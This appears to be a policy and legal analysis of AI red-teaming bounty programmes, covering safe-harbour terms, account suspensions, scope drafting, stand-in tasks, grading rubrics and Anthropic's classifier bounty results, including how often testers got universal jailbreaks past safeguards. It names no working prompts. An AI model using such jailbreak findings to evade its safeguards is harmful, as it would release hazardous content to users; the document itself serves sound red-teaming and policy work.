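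Anthropic's public page for its model-safety bounty has no safe-harbour clause. However, Anthropic gives testers a model alias for "authorized red-teaming activities", which is permission in itself, and the terms it sends to accepted testers may offer more protection. HackerOne hosts the bounty but lets sponsors decide whether to adopt the AI statement. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to its request for comment.

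GitHub has unusually detailed terms for its security bounty. It promises not to sue or notify the police over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy, so the promise can still protect a tester who breaks a rule by mistake. The table compares these terms with the model terms that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

| Promise to the tester | HackerOne's AI statement | Anthropic's disclosure policy | GitHub's terms | Longpre and colleagues' proposal |
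|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not to report the tester | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| To lift conflicting terms of service | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| To speak up if someone else sues | Yes, on request | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Not to penalise the account | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | All reasonable efforts |
| Who judges good faith | Not stated | Anthropic alone | GitHub alone | Not the company alone |

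### Legal protection and account suspension

Longpre and colleagues divide their proposal into a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which protects their accounts. A researcher needs both, because a company's automated moderation may close the account early in the test even if the company has promised not to sue.

HackerOne's AI statement covers legal action but not account closure. A tester could make a good argument that a company can't exempt them from its usage policy and then close their account for breaking it. But many companies' terms let them close an account without giving a reason, and winning the argument months later would be too late for the research.

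Longpre's group suggest two ways to protect researchers' accounts. The first is for universities, non-profits or public bodies to approve researchers beforehand, with each organisation accountable for any misuse of the credentials it hands out. The second is to review suspensions afterwards, with published criteria, reasons for each decision and an appeal.

Prior approval prevents interruptions but favours people with institutional connections. Anyone can appeal, but testers have no access while they wait. A ten-day appeal could take up most of a bounty that lasts a few weeks.

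Bounty sponsors can avoid much of this because they already know who their testers are. Anthropic's model alias should help it distinguish testers from ordinary users. But Anthropic says its programme is partly meant to check whether its monitoring detects vulnerabilities, so testers should expect to trigger that monitoring. OpenAI's bio bounty requires an existing ChatGPT account, which may hold years of a tester's personal or professional work. Testers could reasonably ask either company, in writing, what happens to an account after an alert.

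### The evidence that companies' terms deter research

Longpre's group reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Repeated suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

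Their evidence that such terms deter people is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some chose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or shared findings only with close contacts. The group acknowledge that their sample left out anyone too worried to do the research at all, so the conversations can't show how much research the terms prevented and may understate it. But the group were also arguing for access they wanted themselves, and they report that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly.

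*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, repeated that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. The brief is based on the 2024 study, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does record some progress. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to some model research after seeing a draft of the study, and Anthropic had started paying for universal jailbreaks. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models if researchers disclosed them properly, but made no explicit legal promise.

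The brief calls for governments to require safe harbours if companies won't adopt them. Voluntary promises may not be enough, because an earlier memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), reports that several companies had indicated they would not change their practices until the government compelled them.

The research had some effect on HackerOne's AI statement. HackerOne lists the 2024 memo among the recommendations it followed, along with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a later paper on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. The promise to speak up for a tester appears in almost the same words in the 2024 proposal. But Longpre's group had themselves drawn on HackerOne's security statement. The AI statement also does not include their proposals on account suspension.

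### External evaluators under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses part of the problem. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the chapter must have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid this only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the requirement mandatory, but it binds only companies that have chosen to follow the code.

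Under the chapter, signatories also agree not to retaliate, through legal or technical action, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. This commitment comes close to combining the two safe harbours that Longpre's group proposed. It is much less useful to a stranger who answers a public bounty, because the company still decides which evaluators to accept.

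### How a tester could enforce the promise

HackerOne calls a safe-harbour statement a "binding commitment", but adds in a disclaimer on the same page that it is not giving legal advice and that each sponsor is responsible for its own programme guidelines. Whether the promise binds the sponsor depends on ordinary law. There seems to be little case law on bounty safe harbours, so the rest of this section applies general legal rules.

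The promise not to sue is most naturally enforced as a contract. A tester accepts it by following the sponsor's terms for testing and reporting, much as Mrs Carlill accepted the smoke-ball company's offer. A contract claim may fail if the tester learned of the clause only after reporting.

A tester without a contract might rely on promissory estoppel. Under section 90 of the Restatement, an American court can enforce a promise if its maker should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. A tester who attacked a model because the company had promised not to sue is a good example. English courts allow this argument mainly as a defence, which is how a tester would normally need to use it. They also traditionally expect the parties to have already had a legal relationship, which a tester with an account has under the terms of service.

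Waiver, which means knowingly giving up a right, is most useful for the terms of service. A sponsor that has said it won't enforce its ban on jailbreaks against testers can't easily sue a tester for breaking that ban. But it can usually reinstate the ban for later testing by giving reasonable notice.

Suppose the company behind the £20,000 offer had adopted HackerOne's AI statement, then sued the tester for breaking its usage policy by making the gory picture. The tester could rely on all three arguments and should win. Winning might still be expensive in the US, where each side usually pays its own lawyers, but in England the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs.

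Anthropic's "sole determination" makes its promise harder to enforce. A court would probably expect Anthropic to judge good faith honestly, as it would when a sponsor has discretion over a reward, but the tester would have to show that the company hadn't. The promise is also subject to Anthropic's legal obligations, a limit that applies to other sponsors whether or not they mention it. For instance, US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, so a company that finds it in a tester's account must report it even if it has promised not to report testers.

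### Prosecutors, other companies and victims

A contract generally binds only the people who make it, and prosecutors act for the state, which is not a party to a company's safe-harbour clause. Longpre's group accept that such a clause protects researchers from civil claims but not from criminal liability. They want governments to provide guidance, and legislation where necessary, for testing that may produce illegal content.

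The sponsor's promise also doesn't stop third parties from suing. If a tester hijacks an agent and it damages a shop's database, the shop has a claim. A celebrity whose face appears in a sexual deepfake might have one too, as might a customer whose messages the tester has read. HackerOne's statement says that third parties "are not bound".

If an outsider sues, the sponsor's promise to speak up may help. A letter confirming that the tester followed the rules could support the tester's account of their intentions, which matters for offences that require intent. But the promise doesn't pay for a lawyer. GitHub expressly refuses to defend or indemnify testers, so it won't cover their costs or losses. Longpre's group use the word "indemnifying" for what they want companies to do, but their model terms contain no promise to pay anything.

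To reduce the risk in another way, before GitHub passes even anonymous details of a report to an affected company, it asks the company to commit in writing not to sue the tester or contact the police. It won't give the company the tester's name without the tester's written permission, though it warns that a court could order it to share information. A sponsor whose agents use other companies' websites could copy these safeguards with little effort.

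### Voatz and the withdrawal of protection

A 2020 dispute involving Voatz shows what can happen when a company becomes less willing to protect testers. Voatz made a smartphone app that a few US counties had used in elections, and it ran a bug bounty on HackerOne. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2020), the company had reported a student researcher to state authorities the previous autumn.

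In February 2020, researchers at MIT published flaws in Voatz's mobile voting app that they said could let an attacker alter, block or expose a vote. Voatz accused them of acting in "bad faith", but an audit it had commissioned then largely confirmed their findings. CyberScoop's *HackerOne cuts ties with mobile voting firm Voatz* reported that Voatz changed its bounty policy that February to say that it couldn't "guarantee safe harbor" for people who accessed its live election systems.

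HackerOne ended Voatz's programme in March, the first time in its eight years that it had expelled a company. It cited Voatz's "pattern of interactions with the research community", so the change to the safe-harbour terms may have been only part of the reason. Voatz denied that it had reduced researchers' protection or reported anyone to the FBI. SearchSecurity's *Voatz disputes claims it was 'kicked off' HackerOne* reports that the company also disputed having been expelled.

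Voatz had a good reason to keep testers away from live elections, where a mistake could affect real votes. It could have explicitly put those systems out of scope. Instead, it said only that it couldn't guarantee protection, which left researchers to guess whether it was forbidding the tests or reserving the right to punish them.

HackerOne's response hurt Voatz's reputation but gave researchers no legal protection. If Voatz had sued someone over a test they carried out in January, the tester would have had to rely on the earlier terms. A court would probably have held Voatz to any promise the tester had already acted on. HackerOne now advises that a sponsor may not remove safe harbour retroactively, and that safe harbour should apply from the time of the research, not only once the tester submits a report.

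Under Anthropic's policy, the old terms still apply to vulnerabilities reported before a policy change, but the policy does not mention tests finished before the change and reported afterwards. A tester in that position could argue that they relied on the old promise. It would be simpler to apply the terms in force when the test was done.

### Who decides what good faith means

Critics of safe harbours can object that a phrase as loose as "good faith" shelters misuse, because anyone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Klyman and colleagues reply in a 2024 memo that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that safe harbours protect only people who follow strict rules. They go too far in claiming that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since a tester can leak a working jailbreak or keep a dangerous answer.

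A better reply, from Longpre's group, is that a legal safe harbour depends on what the person did. A court can look at the prompts, whether the person reported the flaw promptly, and what they did with the answers. Someone who sold the jailbreak would lose the protection. This works well for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less well for accounts, because an attacker benefits from every hour an account stays open while the company considers a false claim of research. The group acknowledge that the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour is telling researchers from attackers without much cost to the company.

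The opposite objection, that the wording leaves honest testers unsure, is more serious. Attackers have little reason to read a safe-harbour clause, but a careful researcher will read it closely and may decide not to start if it is unclear. HackerOne's definition requires the research to be "designed to avoid any harm". It is unclear whether a tester may save a model's detailed answer about a pathogen as proof, or for how long.

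The reward raises a similar doubt about good faith, because someone who spends a month on a jailbreak to win $35,000 may care more about the money than about safety. HackerOne's definition depends partly on how the tester uses the results, so a person who sends them only to the sponsor should qualify. But "good-faith testing" is vague enough that a hostile sponsor could argue otherwise.

HackerOne advises that the sponsor shouldn't decide such questions alone, and that the two sides should look to best practice if they can't agree. That may not help much in AI testing, because Longpre's group found that researchers disagreed about basic matters, including which kinds of red-teaming were acceptable and whether to publish prompts. HackerOne's advice is also in its guidance, not in the statement that sponsors adopt.

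A sponsor could answer both objections by listing a few things testers may do, such as keeping proof until the sponsor has reviewed it, and a few that always end the protection, such as selling a jailbreak. HackerOne and GitHub tell testers to ask first when they are unsure, and GitHub treats having asked as significant evidence of good faith. Neither sets a deadline for its answer, so the tester may have to choose between waiting and taking the risk.

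### What a protected tester may publish

A safe harbour for research doesn't necessarily cover publication. HackerOne's AI statement protects testing and reporting to the sponsor but contains no promise about blog posts or academic papers. A tester who signs a non-disclosure agreement and then publishes a jailbreak could be sued for breaching it, even if the testing was protected.

Schneier (2020), in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, reproduced a complaint that sponsors use the reward as a carrot and safe harbour as a stick. If the protection is conditional on confidentiality, a researcher who speaks out may lose both the money and the promise not to sue. The complaint concerned security bounties, but it applies at least as well to private jailbreak programmes.

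The most important confidentiality term is how long a tester must stay silent. Longpre's group propose keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. OpenAI's security rules required testers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of a report. Because this was only an aim, a tester whose report had gone unanswered for a year would still have needed permission to publish. The public page for Anthropic's model-safety bounty gives no end date for confidentiality, even for jailbreaks that the company has fixed.

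Even a fixed jailbreak may still work on another company's model, which is a good reason to keep it secret but also a reason to let the tester warn that company. Anthropic encourages researchers in its disclosure policy to report a flaw to every company it affects and promises never to restrict such reports, but in its bounty terms it forbids testers to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. A tester who finds that the same prompt works on Claude and ChatGPT therefore can't be sure of being allowed to warn OpenAI.

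The law limits the confidentiality a sponsor can enforce. In the US, a federal statute protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. English courts can refuse to enforce confidentiality when disclosure is in the public interest. Neither rule gives a tester a general right to publish, and a jailbreak alone doesn't show that a company has broken the law. Testers who want to write about their work should agree on publication terms before they sign, ideally including a fixed date after which they can describe a flaw without giving the technique.

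## Scope rules that keep testing lawful without weakening safeguards

A sponsor can prevent many of these disputes by writing more specific terms. The £20,000 offer caused trouble because it didn't specify which account testers should use, which images they should aim for, or what they should do if the model produced something illegal.

### Naming the system, the account and the targets

A scope clause should name the model version, the product and the account that testers must use, because the sponsor's permission may not extend to anything else. A dedicated account also makes results easier to prove. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers in Anthropic's 2024 bounty had to send the message IDs for their results, so that staff could look up the exact prompts and answers and grade them again. Without such a record, the tester and the sponsor can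 disagree about what the model said. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed in 2026 to have got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model.

The clause should also put every system the sponsor doesn't control off limits. SC Media's *Vercel offers $1 million in bounties for sandbox hacks* describes a security challenge with an unusually clear target. The cloud company asked testers to break out of one isolated environment and listed the results it would pay for, with a top reward of $50,000 for reaching another customer's data. A sponsor that rewards this kind of result should create a dummy customer for testers to attack, since it can't be sure a real customer would agree.

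For AI agents, the sponsor should block connections to outside systems as well as forbid them, because an agent may ignore a written rule.

### Using stand-in tasks

A stand-in task is a test question or action that shows a safeguard has failed without producing the worst content. For the £20,000 offer, the company could list ten gory pictures that its policy bans but the law allows. Its lawyers could check all ten before anyone tried to make them, and testers would know exactly what to produce.

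The reward should depend on proof that the safeguard failed, not on how shocking the picture is. A sponsor that pays more for worse pictures gives testers a reason to go as close to the legal limit as they dare. A flat fee for each listed picture removes that incentive.

This is harder to do in biology, where a vague answer may not be a failure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic bounty that multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer with at least 75% of the detail that an unguarded model would give. The bonus helps Anthropic measure danger better, but it also encourages testers to obtain more hazardous text, which could be a problem for a tester in the UK under section 58 of the Terrorism Act. A sponsor can reduce that risk by keeping the answers on its own system and asking testers only for message IDs.

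The terms should also specify whether a fault in the surrounding software counts. One report in the 2024 bounty looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic did not count it as one. The cause was a programming error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. An attacker would still have received the text, so a sponsor that wants to exclude such faults should say so before testing starts.

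### What success on a stand-in task proves

A tester who gets the model to produce one of the ten gory pictures on the programme's list has shown that the safeguards let through something they should have blocked. The same technique may not work for a more serious harm, because the company may use a separate, stricter filter for sexual images of children. Even a model that refuses all ten requests might still produce illegal images.

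The task can be even more harmless than gore. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) took benign tasks with checkable answers, made them look harmful, and compared how well models did with and without a jailbreak. A sponsor could similarly set up a test filter to block pictures of bicycles, which are legal to make. Beating that filter would show only that a filter of the same design can fail, because the real one would have been trained on different examples.

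A model can also comply and still give a poor answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks generally made answers less coherent, less factual or less detailed. A sponsor that counted every non-refusal as a success would therefore overstate the danger.

That finding is less reassuring for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions in place of dangerous ones. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

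Their advice assumes that results on ordinary science questions carry over to dangerous ones. Even within the study, jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed only recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to act as an agent, performance fell by 40% on average. A sponsor that used only recall questions might therefore overestimate how much a jailbreak would help someone with a long and complicated project.

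*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking how well a stand-in predicts results on other tasks before anyone relies on it. One suggested minimum is an R² above 0.25 on new data. R² measures how much of the variation in one set of results can be predicted from another, so this is a low bar: a stand-in could pass with nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. Even so, a company can't lawfully attempt this check for sexual images of children, because it would have to produce the real images for comparison. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, accepts in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that these legal limits restrict what testing can reveal, but still thinks lawful tests give companies useful information about their safeguards.

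### How grading rubrics narrow the gap

A rubric is a marking scheme, which lets a sponsor check whether an answer is detailed enough to matter. Anthropic's 2024 bounty graded answers in four steps:

1. A model without safeguards answered each test question.
2. A language model turned those answers into a list of the key points they had in common.
3. Another model counted how many of those points a tester's answer contained.
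4. The answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average.

For example, if the unguarded model averaged ten points out of twelve, a tester's answer needed five points to pass. A vague reply would fail even though the model had not refused.

Under this method, an answer can score well by mentioning the right points without being much use. Sharma and colleagues concluded that successful testers had mostly exploited the marking scheme rather than really defeating the safeguards. One answer scored eight out of twelve, against ten for an unguarded answer, but the reviewers found it less useful for causing harm. A tester who meets the announced threshold still has a good claim to the money, so a sponsor that wants an expert to make the final decision should say so in the terms.

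Anthropic later gave testers its old questions with their rubrics, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, which made it harder to prepare for a known test. A sponsor could go further by keeping one or two questions secret until the final assessment, as long as it tells testers they exist.

Results depend heavily on the choice of questions. In the 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports contained an adequate answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Sharma's group recommquends using questions that a real attacker would need to answer. This kind of rubric can't be used for illegal images, because the sponsor would first have to make some.

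### Results of Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

About 800 people applied for the 2024 bounty and Anthropic invited 405, most of them after a language model had scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic discarded nine because they attacked the wrong subject.

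No report contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, the best report contained answers to five, and the best tester got answers to six across several reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too restrictive to release.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same title as the research paper, reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had ended after five days, the safeguards would have looked much stronger.

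| Programme | Participants | Estimated hours | Result | Total paid |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 2024 bounty | 183 active | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | No universal jailbreak | $95,000 |
| February 2025 public challenge | 339 | 3,700 | Four cleared all levels; one universal jailbreak | $55,000 |
| Later bounty on a production system | Not stated | 1,736 | No universal jailbreak; one serious partial one | Not stated |

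The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have repaired a live product. The grader mistakenly refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question, though Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes. Sponsors should offer a second marking, since even a rare error could cost somebody $20,000.

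Sharma and colleagues also used the 2024 results to estimate what an attacker could achieve in practice. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step would be about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). If the attacker could try each step three times and recognise a good answer, each step would succeed 93.6% of the time, and the overall chance would rise to about 52%. The researchers call their model illustrative, and it depends heavily on whether attackers can tell good answers from bad ones.

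The later results come from the bounty that Cunningham's group describe, in which testers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system and found one jailbreak that answered more than five of the eight questions. An older system had yielded 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, and four of those jailbreaks answered every question at half the detail of an unguarded model. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none if the attempts were independent. The figures therefore suggest an improvement but don't prove one.

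A bounty can also miss a jailbreak. Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Excluding and reporting unlawful output

The terms should list forbidden outputs by offence, in plain language, such as "no sexual images of children, including invented ones". A rule like "no illegal content" leaves testers to work out the law for themselves. The list should forbid testers from requesting or submitting such images, because an attempt can be a crime even if the model refuses. It must also make clear that these outputs are prohibited, not just unpaid. A general ban on anything else unlawful can cover offences that the list leaves out.

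An unlawful image may still appear by accident, and Tech Coalition recommends having a procedure ready before testing begins. The tester should stop immediately, write down the time and message ID, and contact a named person at the company without attaching the image.

Forwarding the image could be a separate offence of distribution, even if the tester sends it only to the sponsor. The image might also reach more people than the tester expects, since HackerOne's staff handled the submissions in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. Taking a screenshot is risky too, because English courts treat copying an indecent image as making one.

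Deleting the image isn't always safe either. Prompt destruction can support a defence to possession in the US, and keeping an image too long can weaken one in England. But destroying evidence to frustrate an investigation is a crime in both countries. In the US, the company must also report such material and preserve what it reports, so staff can't simply delete the logs.

A tester who finds such an image therefore needs legal advice within hours. The company should provide an urgent contact who can explain how to reach the police or the relevant reporting body. Because that person works for the company, the tester may also need a separate lawyer.

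### Storage, notice and governing law

Lawful output can also be dangerous to keep. The terms should state where testers may store hazardous answers, who may see them and when to delete them. A deletion deadline reduces the risk of a leak but can leave a tester without evidence if the sponsor refuses to pay, so the sponsor should promise to keep its own logs until any dispute is over.

Changes to the scope should take effect after a fixed notice period, such as thirty days, and should not apply to tests already carried out. OpenAI gave testers 18 days when it replaced its GPT-5.5 bounty in July 2026. A sponsor can reserve the right to stop testing at once if it discovers a serious danger, and still pay for anything testers found before the stop.

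The terms should also name a governing law so that both sides know how a court will interpret the contract. This choice doesn't change the criminal law where the tester lives. A programme that accepts testers from only one country can check its task list against that country's offences, but it will lose good testers elsewhere. A larger sponsor could pay for the same check in several countries.

### Does a wider scope weaken protection?

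Paying the same testers for more kinds of failure adds little risk. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's 2024 bounty aimed for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He had a point, though Anthropic did pay testers according to how many questions they got answered. It later cut the rewards for less universal jailbreaks to encourage testers to look for universal ones. That may be a sensible use of a limited budget, but the reason is cost, not safety, since paying an admitted tester for a partial result doesn't help attackers.

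Letting more people in is riskier, but the main argument for it is that more testers may find more failures. Participants in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak within a week, while the selected group in 2024 had not found one in two months. The two groups faced different questions and conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra people contributed.

Results from outside Anthropic also support wider testing. Andre Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. The corresponding figures were 130 for Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. 0DIN pays the public for jailbreaks, so it has an interest in showing that they matter, and it may count some that Anthropic would consider trivial. Still, a developer would presumably want to know that 11 known techniques work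 on its new model.

The argument against open testing programmes is that every new tester might keep, share or sell a working technique. A grader that confirms which answers are accurate could also help an attacker, and an open invitation lets attackers claim they were only testing.

Dedicated accounts mostly prevent people from passing off misuse as authorised testing. If the terms allow testing only through accounts the sponsor has issued, someone using an ordinary account can't claim to have permission. But the sponsor can then watch every attempt. It might notice a successful jailbreak, fix the flaw before the tester reports it, and then say the report contains nothing new. The terms should therefore date a discovery from the first success in the logs.

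Sponsors also need to monitor for people who want free access to a model but don't intend to test it. When Cunningham's group counted testing attempts, they left out users whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less. That cutoff is reasonable for statistics but would be a bad rule for removing people from a programme, because a tester with a very good jailbreak would also get few refusals.

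Vetting keeps out careless applicants, but a determined attacker can write a convincing answer about ethics. Vetting also lets a company choose who criticises it. Independent organisations could approve testers instead, as Longpre and colleagues proposed. Delaying publication gives the company time to repair a flaw, but the delay should end on a fixed date so that the company can't suppress an embarrassing result.

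On balance, sponsors should open low-risk stand-in tasks to the public and require vetting for tests that produce hazardous information. Newcomers who do well in the public programme could then earn a place in the private one. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests a similar test environment. It also recommends that companies study whether their bounties make much difference, which would help settle how many testers they need.

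A company can also learn from more people without giving them access to anything. In May 2025 Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media or other public forums. Those techniques were already public, so reporting them added no danger.

### The £20,000 offer, redrafted

The company could replace its original sentence with these terms:

> We will pay £2,000 for the first working prompt we receive for each of the ten pictures on our test list. Our policy bans all ten, but they are lawful in England. A prompt works if version 4 of our image model produces the picture in at least four of ten trials that we run. Adults in England may apply. Use only typed prompts and the test account we issue. Send us prompts and message IDs, not pictures, and delete lawful pictures within seven days. Do not request sexual images of children, extreme pornography,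 sexual images of real people or anything else unlawful to make or keep. If any such material appears, stop, do not copy or forward it, and ring our legal line immediately. Do not test other companies' systems. We authorise testing within these terms and will not sue you or close your account for it. We will give thirty days' notice of any change to these terms, and no change will affect earlier tests. English law applies.

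| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Ten listed pictures replace "any image our policy bans" | Nobody needs a court to decide whether the offer covers illegal images |
| £2,000 for the first prompt for each picture | Partial success earns money, and the company owes £20,000 at most |
| A named version and ten trials | Both sides know the target and the test before they start |
| Four successes in ten | A safeguard that fails 40% of the time needs fixing, even though it holds more often than not |
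| Typed prompts from an issued account | The offer clearly excludes breaking into servers, and the logs show who did what |
| Applicants in England only | The lawyers have to check the pictures against one country's criminal law |
| Message IDs and a deletion date | Fewer copies exist, and the company can still verify the result |
| Named prohibitions and an urgent contact | A tester knows what never to request and what to do after an accident |
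| A ban on testing other companies' systems | The company can't give permission on their behalf |
| Authorisation and a promise about lawsuits and accounts | The company can't invite a test and then punish someone for doing it |
| Thirty days' notice and a governing law | Testers can plan their work and know which contract rules apply |

Under these terms, the tester with the gory picture would earn £2,000 if the picture matched one on the list and the prompt passed the trials. The tester with the illegal image would have no permission and no claim to payment. The company would no longer pay for lawful failures it had not thought to list, which is a real loss. It could invite reports of those failures through a separate form and add the best ones to the next list.

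### What only legislation can change

The redrafted offer avoids illegal images by not testing for them, so the company still won't know whether its model can produce sexual images of children. Better wording can't solve this, because the company has no power to permit the test. The Tech Coalition has written a standard form for telling NCMEC when a reported image came from testing and has no typical suspect or victim. This should help the police decide which reports are urgent, but such a form doesn't give the tester a defence.

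Legislation could let a few authorised testers run the stand-in tasks and the real test on the same model, measure how well one predicts the other, and publish the results without the images. If a set of gory pictures predicted the real test well, companies could use it with outside testers who had no special permission. The UK's testing defence could allow this once ministers have made the regulations, and Congress would need to create something similar for American companies.

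Legislation would also have to cover the other risks that a sponsor can't remove. A UK tester who keeps a model's answers about biological weapons needs a more certain defence than "reasonable excuse". Security researchers who enter a system without permission but in good faith need protection that doesn't depend on a prosecutor's policy. Because many programmes cross borders, each country would have to decide whether to recognise testers authorised by another.
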